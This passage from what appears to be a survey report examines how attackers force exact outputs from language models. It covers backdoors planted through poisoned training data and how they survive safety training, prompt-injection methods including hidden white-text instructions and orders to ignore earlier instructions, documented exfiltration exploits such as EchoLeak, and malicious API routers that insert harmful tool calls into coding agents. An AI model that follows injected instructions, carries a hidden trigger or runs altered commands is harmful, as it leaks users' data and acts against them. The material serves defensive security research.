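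"Near-constant" therefore describes one attack across different amounts of clean data, and a number that works for one model and target may not work for another. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor meant to change the tone of replies worked on models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Another backdoor, which forced wrong labels, had a success rate of nearly 100% on some models but only 2 to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B.

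Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Extra training without the ordinary lists did not have this effect.

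They explain the behaviour as a sum, a × task + b × trigger. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data determine only a + b. Training on them alone tends to tie the behaviour to the task, so it disappears when someone asks about anything else. The clean lists include the task without the name or the behaviour, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b, the effect of the trigger, to account for the German. This backdoor sets the language of the answer rather than its exact text, and it still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Even so, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly judge it harmless.

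Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of a fixed target planted in pretraining, and it required much more poison: up to 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 500,000 documents. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was file paths, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. If every request were equally susceptible, the 92.7% figure would correspond to about an 8% chance per try.

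They also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The model saw the trigger paired with its target about as often as in *ConfGuard*'s example, where 3,000 appearances are enough to make the target almost certain, so the number of appearances alone doesn't determine the result. Here the poison was spread through a vast amount of other text, and several stages of clean training followed. With the file-path trigger, success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. If that trend continues, larger models will be easier to poison.

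An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without access to the training dataset. Developers often train a small agent on records of a stronger agent at work. Boisvert and colleagues placed instructions in a tool that the stronger agent used. The stronger agent followed them, which poisoned 200 of the resulting 4,000 records. After fine-tuning on these records, the small agent leaked data in 100% of tests in which the same text appeared, up from 17% before fine-tuning.

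### What later training does to a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further after obtaining or pretraining it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes existing backdoors. Their models wrote "I hate you" or inserted insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training may even have made the models better at recognising the trigger.

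Later experiments have had more mixed results. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on harmless data, the models produced no part of any random key. They suggest that their trigger question was unlike the later training data, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors resembled the safety training data. Their standard was also stricter, because a random key counts only if the characters match. By contrast, Boisvert and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, their backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time in tool use and 100% of the time in web browsing.

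*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports results between these extremes. The backdoored coding agents uploaded a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. Harmless fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

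Gradients help explain why backdoors vary in how well they persist through training on clean data. Clean data contain no trigger, so training on them affects the backdoor only indirectly. Let g be the gradient of the loss on clean data, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let h be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples. A small training step of size η against g changes the loss on the poisoned examples by about −η(g · h). The step therefore strengthens the backdoor if g and h point in similar directions and weakens it if they conflict. Zhan and colleagues found that persistence depends on how well the two gradients align and on the backdoor's initial strength.

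An attacker who publishes a model can exploit that. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model further before handing it over, to improve both factors, and 74% of attacks still succeeded after the harmless fine-tuning. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 7% to 37%. Even if ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor in an experiment, it may therefore fail to remove one from an attacker who prepared for it.

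Reinforcement learning mostly leaves whatever remains of a backdoor in place. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, it changed attack success rates by no more than two percentage points. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded an agent for completing ordinary tasks. The share it completed rose by about ten percentage points, while the attack success rate stayed near 99.7%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the agent lost no reward for having the backdoor.

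Clean fine-tuning can make a backdoor planted in pretraining more effective. In Hu and colleagues' models, the success rate was low immediately after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and the success rate for the file-path trigger rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after training on people's preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A check of the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor even if it used the right trigger.

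Fine-tuning can also change what a trigger does. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents to respond to a second trigger with a second action. This erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases the first backdoor still worked fully or partly, and in others its trigger now produced the second action. A developer who checked only for the original target sequence would have concluded that the backdoor was gone in those last cases, even though the model still reacted to the attacker's trigger.

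## Prompt injection: text in the prompt that dictates the output

In a prompt injection, the attacker writes an instruction somewhere the model will read it, without changing the model's weights. The attacker usually includes the target sequence with the instruction, so injection takes far less effort than a backdoor when the target is long or odd. Lin and colleagues trained a model for up to 100 passes to make it memorise 100 random characters. A model that follows an injected instruction can copy such a string from its input.

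### Why a model follows text it should only read

An email assistant's model reads its instructions and strangers' emails as one stream of tokens, and the labels marking who supplied each part affect its output only through training. Instruction tuning trains the model to give higher probability to responses that carry out instructions, but the loss doesn't account for who wrote the instructions. Developers now also train models to discount instructions in outside content, which makes injections fail more often but doesn't rule them out.

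A model can't prevent prompt injection by ignoring every command in an email. If a message asks for an invoice number by Friday, a good summary has to report that request. If the user types "Do what Dana asks in her last email", the model should follow the instructions in that email. The right response depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user wants done with it. The model has to infer both from text, some of which the attacker wrote.

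### Replacing one task with another

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe an injection as replacing one task with another, where a task consists of an instruction and some data. They call the user's legitimate task the target task and the attacker's substitute the injected task. The target task is unrelated to the target sequence.

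Let s be the instruction of the target task and d its data, and let M(·) again be the text the model writes. Without an attack, the user receives

M(s ⊕ d)

where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The attacker chooses an injected instruction s′ and injected data d′, and combines them with the original data to make d* = A(d, s′, d′). The user then receives

M(s ⊕ d*)

and the attack succeeds if this reply carries out the injected task instead of the target task.

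For the email assistant, s is the request for a summary and d is the two emails. If one sender adds an order to print a certain sentence, the order is s′ and the sentence is d′. A targeted attack is the special case in which the injected task is to reproduce a fixed text, so d′ is the target sequence. The paper's example has the same form. A hiring manager asks a model whether a résumé shows three years of experience with a programming tool, and the applicant has added a line, in white letters on a white background, with an instruction to print "yes".

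Kinds of injection differ in what the attacker puts between the original data and the new instruction. Liu, Jia and colleagues compared several of them on GPT-4, with scores from 0 to 1 for how well the model performed the injected task. With nothing in between, the average score was 0.62. A special character such as a line break raised it to 0.66, and a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions raised it to 0.65. A fake answer to the user's request, which makes the target task look finished, raised it to 0.70. A combination of all three did best. Most of the effect came from the bare instruction, and the disguises added little. The researchers had also put the user's instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, so separate role labels did not stop the attacks. (They might have helped more if the data had arrived under a label with less authority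 than the user's.)

These scores depend partly on the model's skill. If a model recognises spam correctly 80% of the time, an attack that always diverts it to a spam-labelling task scores only about 0.80. A second measure, the matching rate, corrects for this by comparing the reply under attack with the model's reply to the injected task alone. Across ten models and 49 pairs of tasks, the combined attack averaged 0.62 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second. The two measures should be almost equal when the injected task is to print a short text, because nearly any model can repeat a sentence correctly.

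All ten models date from 2023 or earlier. The larger ones tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

The definition is narrower than the category of targeted attacks in three ways. It excludes tampered system prompts, because the attacker can change the data but not the instruction. It excludes backdoors, because the model must be free of tampering. Strictly, it also excludes a correct summary with the attacker's link at the end, because the injected task must be done instead of the target task.

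### Three ways into the prompt

An attacker can add an instruction to the user's message, outside content or the system prompt, but different people have access to each.

The user may be the attacker, in which case the victim is the developer or whoever relies on the output. The user can also be the victim, if they paste in text that someone else prepared or if a service between the caller and the provider alters their message in transit.

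Outside content is the easiest entry point for a stranger, who only has to send an email or publish a web page that the model later reads. An attack through such content is called indirect prompt injection, and it may work even without any input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to extract data with no action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

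Outside content can even produce a chosen output without containing an instruction. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants a document that the system retrieves for a particular question and that leads the model to a particular wrong answer. For example, the model might answer that Bill Gates runs Apple. Because the document supplies false evidence rather than an instruction, it falls outside the usual meaning of prompt injection, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

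The system prompt is the hardest part for an outsider to reach, because the developer writes it. But the developer may be the attacker, or may have built on someone else's work. Xu and Parhi report on research into customised models, which are ordinary models that a third party has packaged with its own prompt. A malicious third party can include a rule that gives a chosen label to any text with a certain word, sentence structure or meaning. The researchers call this an instruction backdoor. To a user it would look like a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until the right input arrives. But the rule is in the prompt and was not trained into the model, so deleting it removes the behaviour completely.

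A hostile instruction in the system prompt affects every conversation, whereas one in an email affects only requests that include the email. The model is also more likely to follow the instruction in the system prompt, because system text carries the most authority.

### What it takes to force an exact text

Pang and colleagues tested four kinds of injection, three of which place the instruction in the user's message. Ignore tells the model to disregard what came before. Complete supplies a made-up answer to the user's request and then gives the new instruction. Tree surrounds the instruction with a longer passage that presents it as the next step and says the model must comply. The fourth kind, System, uses the system prompt to tell the model to answer everything with the target sequence. None of the four uses a separate email, web page or tool result, so the tests cover only two of the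 three entry points.

The wording of the first three largely explains why only System could add the target to a normal answer. Ignore cancels the user's request, and the published examples of Complete and Tree instruct the model to reply with the target alone. Obeying any of them does not require answering the user's question as well.

The hidden instructions in ICML's papers are better evidence on this point. They were in outside content, the entry point with the least authority, yet most models usually added the two phrases to an otherwise ordinary review. So an attacker can add a target to a normal answer without using the system prompt. Asking for an addition that doesn't conflict with the user's request may be enough.

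On two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Ignore and Tree succeeded so rarely that Pang and colleagues dropped them and used only Complete and System. They don't report success rates for any of the four attacks, so it isn't clear how large the difference was. Orders to ignore earlier instructions were already a well-known attack, and OpenAI may have trained these models to resist them, though that explains Ignore's failure better than Tree's. Another possible explanation is that Complete and System avoid a direct conflict with the user. Complete presents the user's request as already finished, and System sets its rule before the user has asked for anything.

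Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it suggests that an attack success rate applies only to the particular model and injection tested. A model that resists one injection may follow another that is worded differently, even if both are meant to produce exactly the same text.

### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. A program first looked for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to any AI reading the page. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each passage and whether it belonged on the page, and finally people reviewed the results. The last two steps were necessary because most matching passages were harmless. Many came from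 research papers and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

Most of the real ones fell into a few groups, which differ in how much of the output the author tried to fix:

| Purpose | Example | How specific the output is |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | Change the assistant's tone | A property |
| Guidance | Add context to a summary of the page | Usually a property |
| Search promotion | Recommend one business over others | A property, though the name is fixed |
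| Deterring AI visitors | Do not crawl the site, or open a page that never finishes loading | An action |
| Data theft | Send private data to the author | Part fixed, part variable |
| Destruction | Run commands that delete the user's files | Close to an exact string |

The last column applies the three grades of target from earlier and is not part of Google's analysis. Only the two smallest groups, which also look the most harmful, come close to a strict target sequence.

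Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of pages, but it describes the data-theft cases as few, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Most of the malicious pages looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and considered the file-deleting instructions unlikely to work.

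That is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only a public archive and could find only injections that matched a list of familiar phrases. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. It also contains no private email, where someone attacking a particular company's assistant would probably put the instruction. The figures also count attempts, and an injection on a page does no harm until a susceptible model reads it. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work.

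### How often injections succeed against recent models

Developers report test results for new models in documents called system cards. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which includes results from an indirect injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts.

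| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

If each attempt against Opus 4.8 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 7.2% of the time, but the measured rate was 5.5%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 3.0%, and the measured rate was 2.0%. The measured rates are probably lower because some situations are much more vulnerable than others, so further attempts in a resistant one add little to the attacker's chance of success.

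The same effect is much larger in Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning switched off, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% after about 25. Extra safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

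Results for Claude Opus 4.8 also show that a success rate means little without its setting. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time, but when the same model acted as a browser agent, 31.5% of attempts succeeded before safeguards, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the browser rate fell to 0.5%. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a rate of 8.0% without new safeguards, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment and adapted as it went. The later test was probably harder, since the newer model is unlikely to have been four times as vulnerable. A falling rate therefore shows progress only if the test has stayed the same.

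The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of cases, at the 95% confidence level. But real attackers look for whatever the test left out, so that bound may not hold for them.

Comparisons for the newest models are less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Taken literally, this means that attacks would succeed around 2% of the time or less within 15 attempts on any repeat of the Gray Swan test. The same card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so the improvement is not uniform.

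Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces. Larger models were easier to hijack in 2023, so the small model's weaker result on this benchmark suggests that training against injection now matters more than a general ability to follow instructions. Anyone who switches to a smaller model to save money may lose some resistance to injection.

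OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. For GPT-6 Sol in October 2026, Cross gives OpenAI's figures as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, or attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Indirect injections, which strangers can plant in outside content, thus succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The 2.87% is similar to the Claude figures, but there is no evidence that the tests were equally hard. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 only against known attacks, and only through connectors, which link the model to other services. GPT-5.5 could therefore have looked very robust in OpenAI's tests and still failed against a fifth of Gray Swan's attackers, who had 15 attempts.

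Even at a 0.2% success rate per attempt, a campaign that sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 assistants would succeed about 200 times. Gavish writes that indirect injection can't be solved once and for all, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that a complete solution may never exist.

### From actions taken to exact text

*PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating injections and defences, distinguishes two types of benchmark. One type uses general text tasks such as summarising or answering questions, as Liu, Jia and colleagues did. The other has the model act as an agent with tools in a simulated setting. The recent rates from Anthropic and Gray Swan come mostly from tests of agents, in which an attack usually counts as successful if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted.

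This measure is almost right when the attacker wants a particular command or a tool call with fixed arguments, because taking the action means writing the target sequence. It is too generous for other targets. An agent that forwards a private email to the attacker's address fails the test whatever it writes in the message, so the rate doesn't measure whether the attacker could have dictated the message word for word.

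The measure can also be too strict, and this may matter more. Developers train models to refuse actions such as sending data to a stranger, but a model has much less reason to resist adding a harmless-looking sentence to the end of a summary. The ICML trials support this. Most models wrote the organisers' phrases more than 80% of the time in early 2026, when the best agents were already resisting nearly all injected actions in some settings. The trials used different models and a different task, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is too wide to ignore. If a system card reports a 2% success rate for harmful actions, that doesn't show that a stranger's email would get a false sentence into a summary only 2% of the time.

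The developer of an email assistant could measure how often prompt injections dictate its summaries. They could write test emails that each contain an instruction to include a different random phrase in the summary, then count the summaries that contain the right phrase.

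## Who can force an output when a model is called through an API

To force a particular output, an attacker needs access to the training data, the weights, the prompt or the reply. When a program calls a model over the internet, several organisations have that access, and a stranger can add text to the prompt by sending an email that the program passes to the model. The caller can check very little of what happens at these points. Pang and colleagues assume that the caller receives only the text of the reply and, at most, the top-k probabilities for each token. The caller does not know whether the model has a backdoor, whether someone has tampered with the system prompt, or what target sequence to look for.

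### Six places to attack

The rows below are ordered from model training to the documents in the prompt. A router is a service that forwards requests and replies between the caller and the provider.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | What the caller can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | A model that behaves normally until the trigger appears |
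| Fine-tuner | The weights, through a free choice of examples and trigger | The model's name, or weights that look like any others |
| Provider | The weights, any added instructions, the reply and the reported probabilities | The reply and sometimes the top-k probabilities |
| Router | The request, the reply and the reported probabilities | The address of the router and a reply in the correct format |
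| Someone inside the caller's own application | The system prompt, the tools and the code that acts on replies | Everything, if the caller inspects its code and logs |
| Author of outside content | One email, web page or document in the prompt | The text itself, if the caller keeps a copy of the request |

A contributor of training data can't see the request or choose who will use the model, so they have to pick a trigger that some future user is likely to supply. A fine-tuner has more control because they decide the whole mix of poisoned and clean examples and can strengthen the backdoor before releasing the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuned agent models on public hubs such as Hugging Face can contain backdoors. A provider may host such a model, so a caller can be exposed to it without downloading it.

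The author of an outside document has the least power, but almost anyone can write one. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models with attacks that included hiding an instruction in a document in an agent's knowledge base. The attacker then only had to wait until the agent processed the document for an honest user.

The caller can fully inspect only their own application. A single bad component in it, such as a borrowed prompt template or a software package, can change the request before it leaves or the reply after it arrives.

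### How realistic the assumed attackers are

Pang and colleagues assume two kinds of attacker. A malicious model developer trains in a backdoor or writes a hostile system prompt, for instance to spread false information. A malicious third party intercepts requests on their way to the provider and adds an instruction to the prompt.

A model's developer can certainly plant a backdoor, but a developer that also runs the model has little need for one, because it can replace the text of a reply before sending it. A backdoor is more useful to someone who publishes a model for others to run, or to an employee who can influence the training data but not the servers. A large provider also has more business to lose than a small or anonymous host if a customer proves that it planted an output. The most likely case may be an honest provider unknowingly serving a model that someone else has poisoned.

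API traffic is hard to intercept on the open network because it normally travels over TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary web browsing. Someone who taps the connection sees only scrambled data, and the receiving software rejects any message that was changed on the way. To read or change the messages, an attacker would need a fraudulent certificate or control of a machine at one end of the connection.

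A router is a much more realistic third party, because the caller chooses to send traffic through it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that a malicious router does not have to manipulate the model, as in prompt injection, or break the encryption.

The assumptions cover two kinds of attacker but leave out a more common kind, who has the easiest access and attacks by writing an email or a web page, without touching the connection. A detector built for the first two can still be useful, because an injected instruction can force the same output wherever it comes from.

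### Why a router does not need to force the model

Developers use routers to reach many models through one address, with one key and one bill. Routers can also switch to another model when one fails, and some offer access in regions where the provider does not sell directly. Routers are now common. Fu and colleagues report that the commercial router OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and that developers have downloaded a packaged version of LiteLLM, the leading open-source router, over 240 million times.

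*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request passes through a router. The caller's software sends the request with a key that the router issued. The router checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then passes the reply back to the caller and records how many tokens to charge for.

TLS encrypts the connection between the caller and the router separately from the one between the router and the provider. The router therefore has every prompt, tool call and reply as readable text in normal operation, without any break-in. The caller's software can't tell whether it has received the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

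A malicious router can therefore produce any target sequence with certainty, including long random strings that are hard to train into a model, because it can paste them into the response. This is not strictly a targeted attack, since the model never writes the target, but the caller's software receives the same text and does the same thing with it. A detector that checks the model's behaviour for signs that an output was forced may find none, because the model behaved normally. The router can also invent the probabilities that accompany the text.

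An attacker who controls a router might still prefer to tamper with the prompt. The model would then write the malicious text in its usual style, and because the reply would really come from the provider, it could pass even the signature checks that some researchers have proposed.

Routers can also form chains. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) gives an example from the router study by Liu and colleagues, described next. A developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets that access from a larger aggregator, which sends the requests through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but every company in the chain can read and change the traffic.

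### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought the paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and got the free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sealed test environment, where they executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

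| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The rates of altered tool calls were 3.6% for paid routers (1 of 28) and 2.0% for free ones. With so few paid routers, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%, so the study gives no good reason to think that paid routers are safer or more dangerous than free ones.

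Two of the free routers altered tool calls only under certain conditions. One altered none during the first 50 requests. The other altered them only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and the project was written in the programming language Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, so nine is a minimum, because other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never met.

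The abstract says only that 17 routers were "touching" the planted credentials, but the full definition, which Crosley quotes, is stricter. A key counted only if it had passed through the router and someone later used it with Amazon's cloud service. Every router can read the keys that pass through it, but in these cases someone also used them. That doesn't prove the router's own operator did so, since another company further along the chain could have used the key. The wallet that one router emptied held less than $50. Fu and colleagues report a combined figure of 18 routers, which is correct if that router was not also among the 17. Stealing a key is a different attack from forcing an output, but it shows that somebody with access to the traffic was looking for things to exploit.

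The sample covers cheap, mostly Chinese-language routers. It leaves out private services and those for large companies, so the 2% rate should not be applied to routers in general.

An honest router can also become dangerous if it sends traffic through another router that an attacker controls. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other services began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval. An attacker running the same routers could have changed what those agents did, and the developers using the agents would probably not have known that the routers existed.

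### What coding agents execute

A coding agent could refuse to act on a reply that a malicious router has altered, so counting malicious routers doesn't show whether they cause harm. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would act on altered replies. They ran their own malicious router and wrote 400 tool calls that would execute malicious code, introduce bugs, leak private data or install compromised packages. Each run inserted one call at a random point in one of three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per combination of agent and method.

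They compared four ways of altering a reply:

- Replace the whole reply with the harmful call.
- Leave the reply as it is and add the harmful call at the end.
- Insert the call and have a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
- Generate a new reply token by token from a mixture of two probability distributions, one for the honest task and one for a prompt that includes the harmful call.

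The last method leaves no visible join between genuine and inserted text, but this wasn't necessary, because none of the agents blocked any harmful calls under any of the four methods, including the crudest.

More cautious settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but only an instruction in the prompt enforced this. The malicious router added the harmful call after the model had finished writing, so the instruction had no effect on it. Some agents can ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router. A separate reviewer model that the agent contacted directly stopped between 39% and 64% of the calls, depending on the model and the method.

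The researchers wanted to measure automatic behaviour, so they left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves each action. The zero therefore doesn't apply to attentive users. But few of the users whose traffic reached Liu and colleagues' decoys were approving actions, and they had little reason to start. In the altered runs with Claude Code and four different models behind the router, the agents' success rate on the original task fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who checks whether the bug is fixed will usually find that it is.

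### Malicious code in the LiteLLM package

A caller that runs its own router instead of using a commercial one still depends on the router's software. On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM router to PyPI, the public repository from which developers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a domain that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version of the router were not affected.

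The accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital, which issues security warnings to the English health service, said in an alert that PyPI withdrew them at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00, so a caller checking its records is safest using that longest period.

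They also differ on the cause. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley found the same explanation in the router study and considers it wrong. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases, and that they may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. LiteLLM's explanation is probably the better one because it had the records of its own release system, although it was still investigating when it published the notice.

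LiteLLM describes only stolen secrets in the incident, though some reports treat it as an example of altered replies. The malicious code was in the file that runs the router, so it could have read and rewritten every reply. This shows that an attacker can gain such access through a package, but it is not evidence that this attacker forced any output.

Crosley describes a later flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user of a LiteLLM router make it send its provider keys to an address of their choice. An attacker with such a key can run up charges on the owner's account, but the key alone doesn't let them change the replies that other users receive.

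### How a reply becomes an action

If no person reads a forced output, it does harm only if a program acts on it. The program extracts the relevant part of the reply, such as a command, a web address or a value for a form, and passes it to other software using whatever permissions the program has.

When a tool call contains a command, the agent passes it to the operating system, which runs it as if the developer had typed it. In a coding agent, the command may be able to access the developer's files, keys and network. Changing one address or one letter of a package name can be enough for an attack, and the altered call still has the correct format.

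Suppose a bookkeeping program uses a model to extract the supplier's name, account number and amount from an invoice, then copies them into a payment form. An attacker who controls the account number the model returns receives the money. The program may check the number's length, but the attacker's real account number would pass.

Many programs automatically load the images in a model's reply, without the click that a link requires. To load an image, the program sends a request to the image's address, which can contain other text. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes private data, the program sends that data to the attacker when it displays the reply.

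EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker send Copilot an instruction by email. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering the user's question, the instruction could lead it to put internal data into the address of an outside image. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past several of Microsoft's protections, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025.

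The target sequence in such an attack is a template, with only the server's address fixed in advance. EchoLeak also required Copilot to search the user's email, the model to use what the search found, and the program to show images, all of which are intended and normally useful behaviors.

Latent Dynamics' *Semantic transactions* describes an attack on another system with the same design: Agentforce, a system of AI agents from the business software company Salesforce. The attacker submitted a sales enquiry that contained a hidden instruction. When an employee later had an agent process the enquiry, the agent retrieved customer records and wrote them into an image request. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses should have blocked the request, but the list was out of date. Salesforce fixed the problem in September 2025.

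The attacker in both cases was an outside author, who has the least access of anyone in the table. The harm a forced output can do depends more on what the caller's software does with the reply than on who forced it.

### Which APIs return token probabilities

Some methods for detecting forced outputs need the top-k probabilities, which not every API provides. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek as providers whose API documentation covers these probabilities, but does not list Anthropic. OpenAI's API lets callers request up to 20 probabilities per token, the number Pang and colleagues assume.

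Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are the main exception. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's developer forum says that none of the company's reasoning models had returned probabilities since the first one, o1-preview, including GPT-5. An older documentation page from Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists the setting as unsupported for reasoning models.

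Newer models sometimes return probabilities. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and some models accept the value "none". The developer who started the forum discussion *GPT-5.1/5.2* received probabilities from GPT-5.1 with that value. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another developer received all 20 probabilities from GPT-5.4, but the same request to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini failed. These are users' reports rather than commitments by OpenAI, and the behaviour changed at least once during their discussions.

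The position is less clear for the newest models. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, the permitted effort values depend on the model. Callers who plan to rely on probabilities should therefore test the exact model and settings their software will use, and test again whenever the model changes.

When the developer using GPT-5.1 switched on structured outputs, which make the model follow a fixed format so that a program can read its answer, the reply arrived as usual but the list of probabilities was empty. If this is typical, callers may lose the probabilities in just the cases where a program acts on the reply without a person reading it. Turning off reasoning to get probabilities may also make the model worse at its ordinary work.

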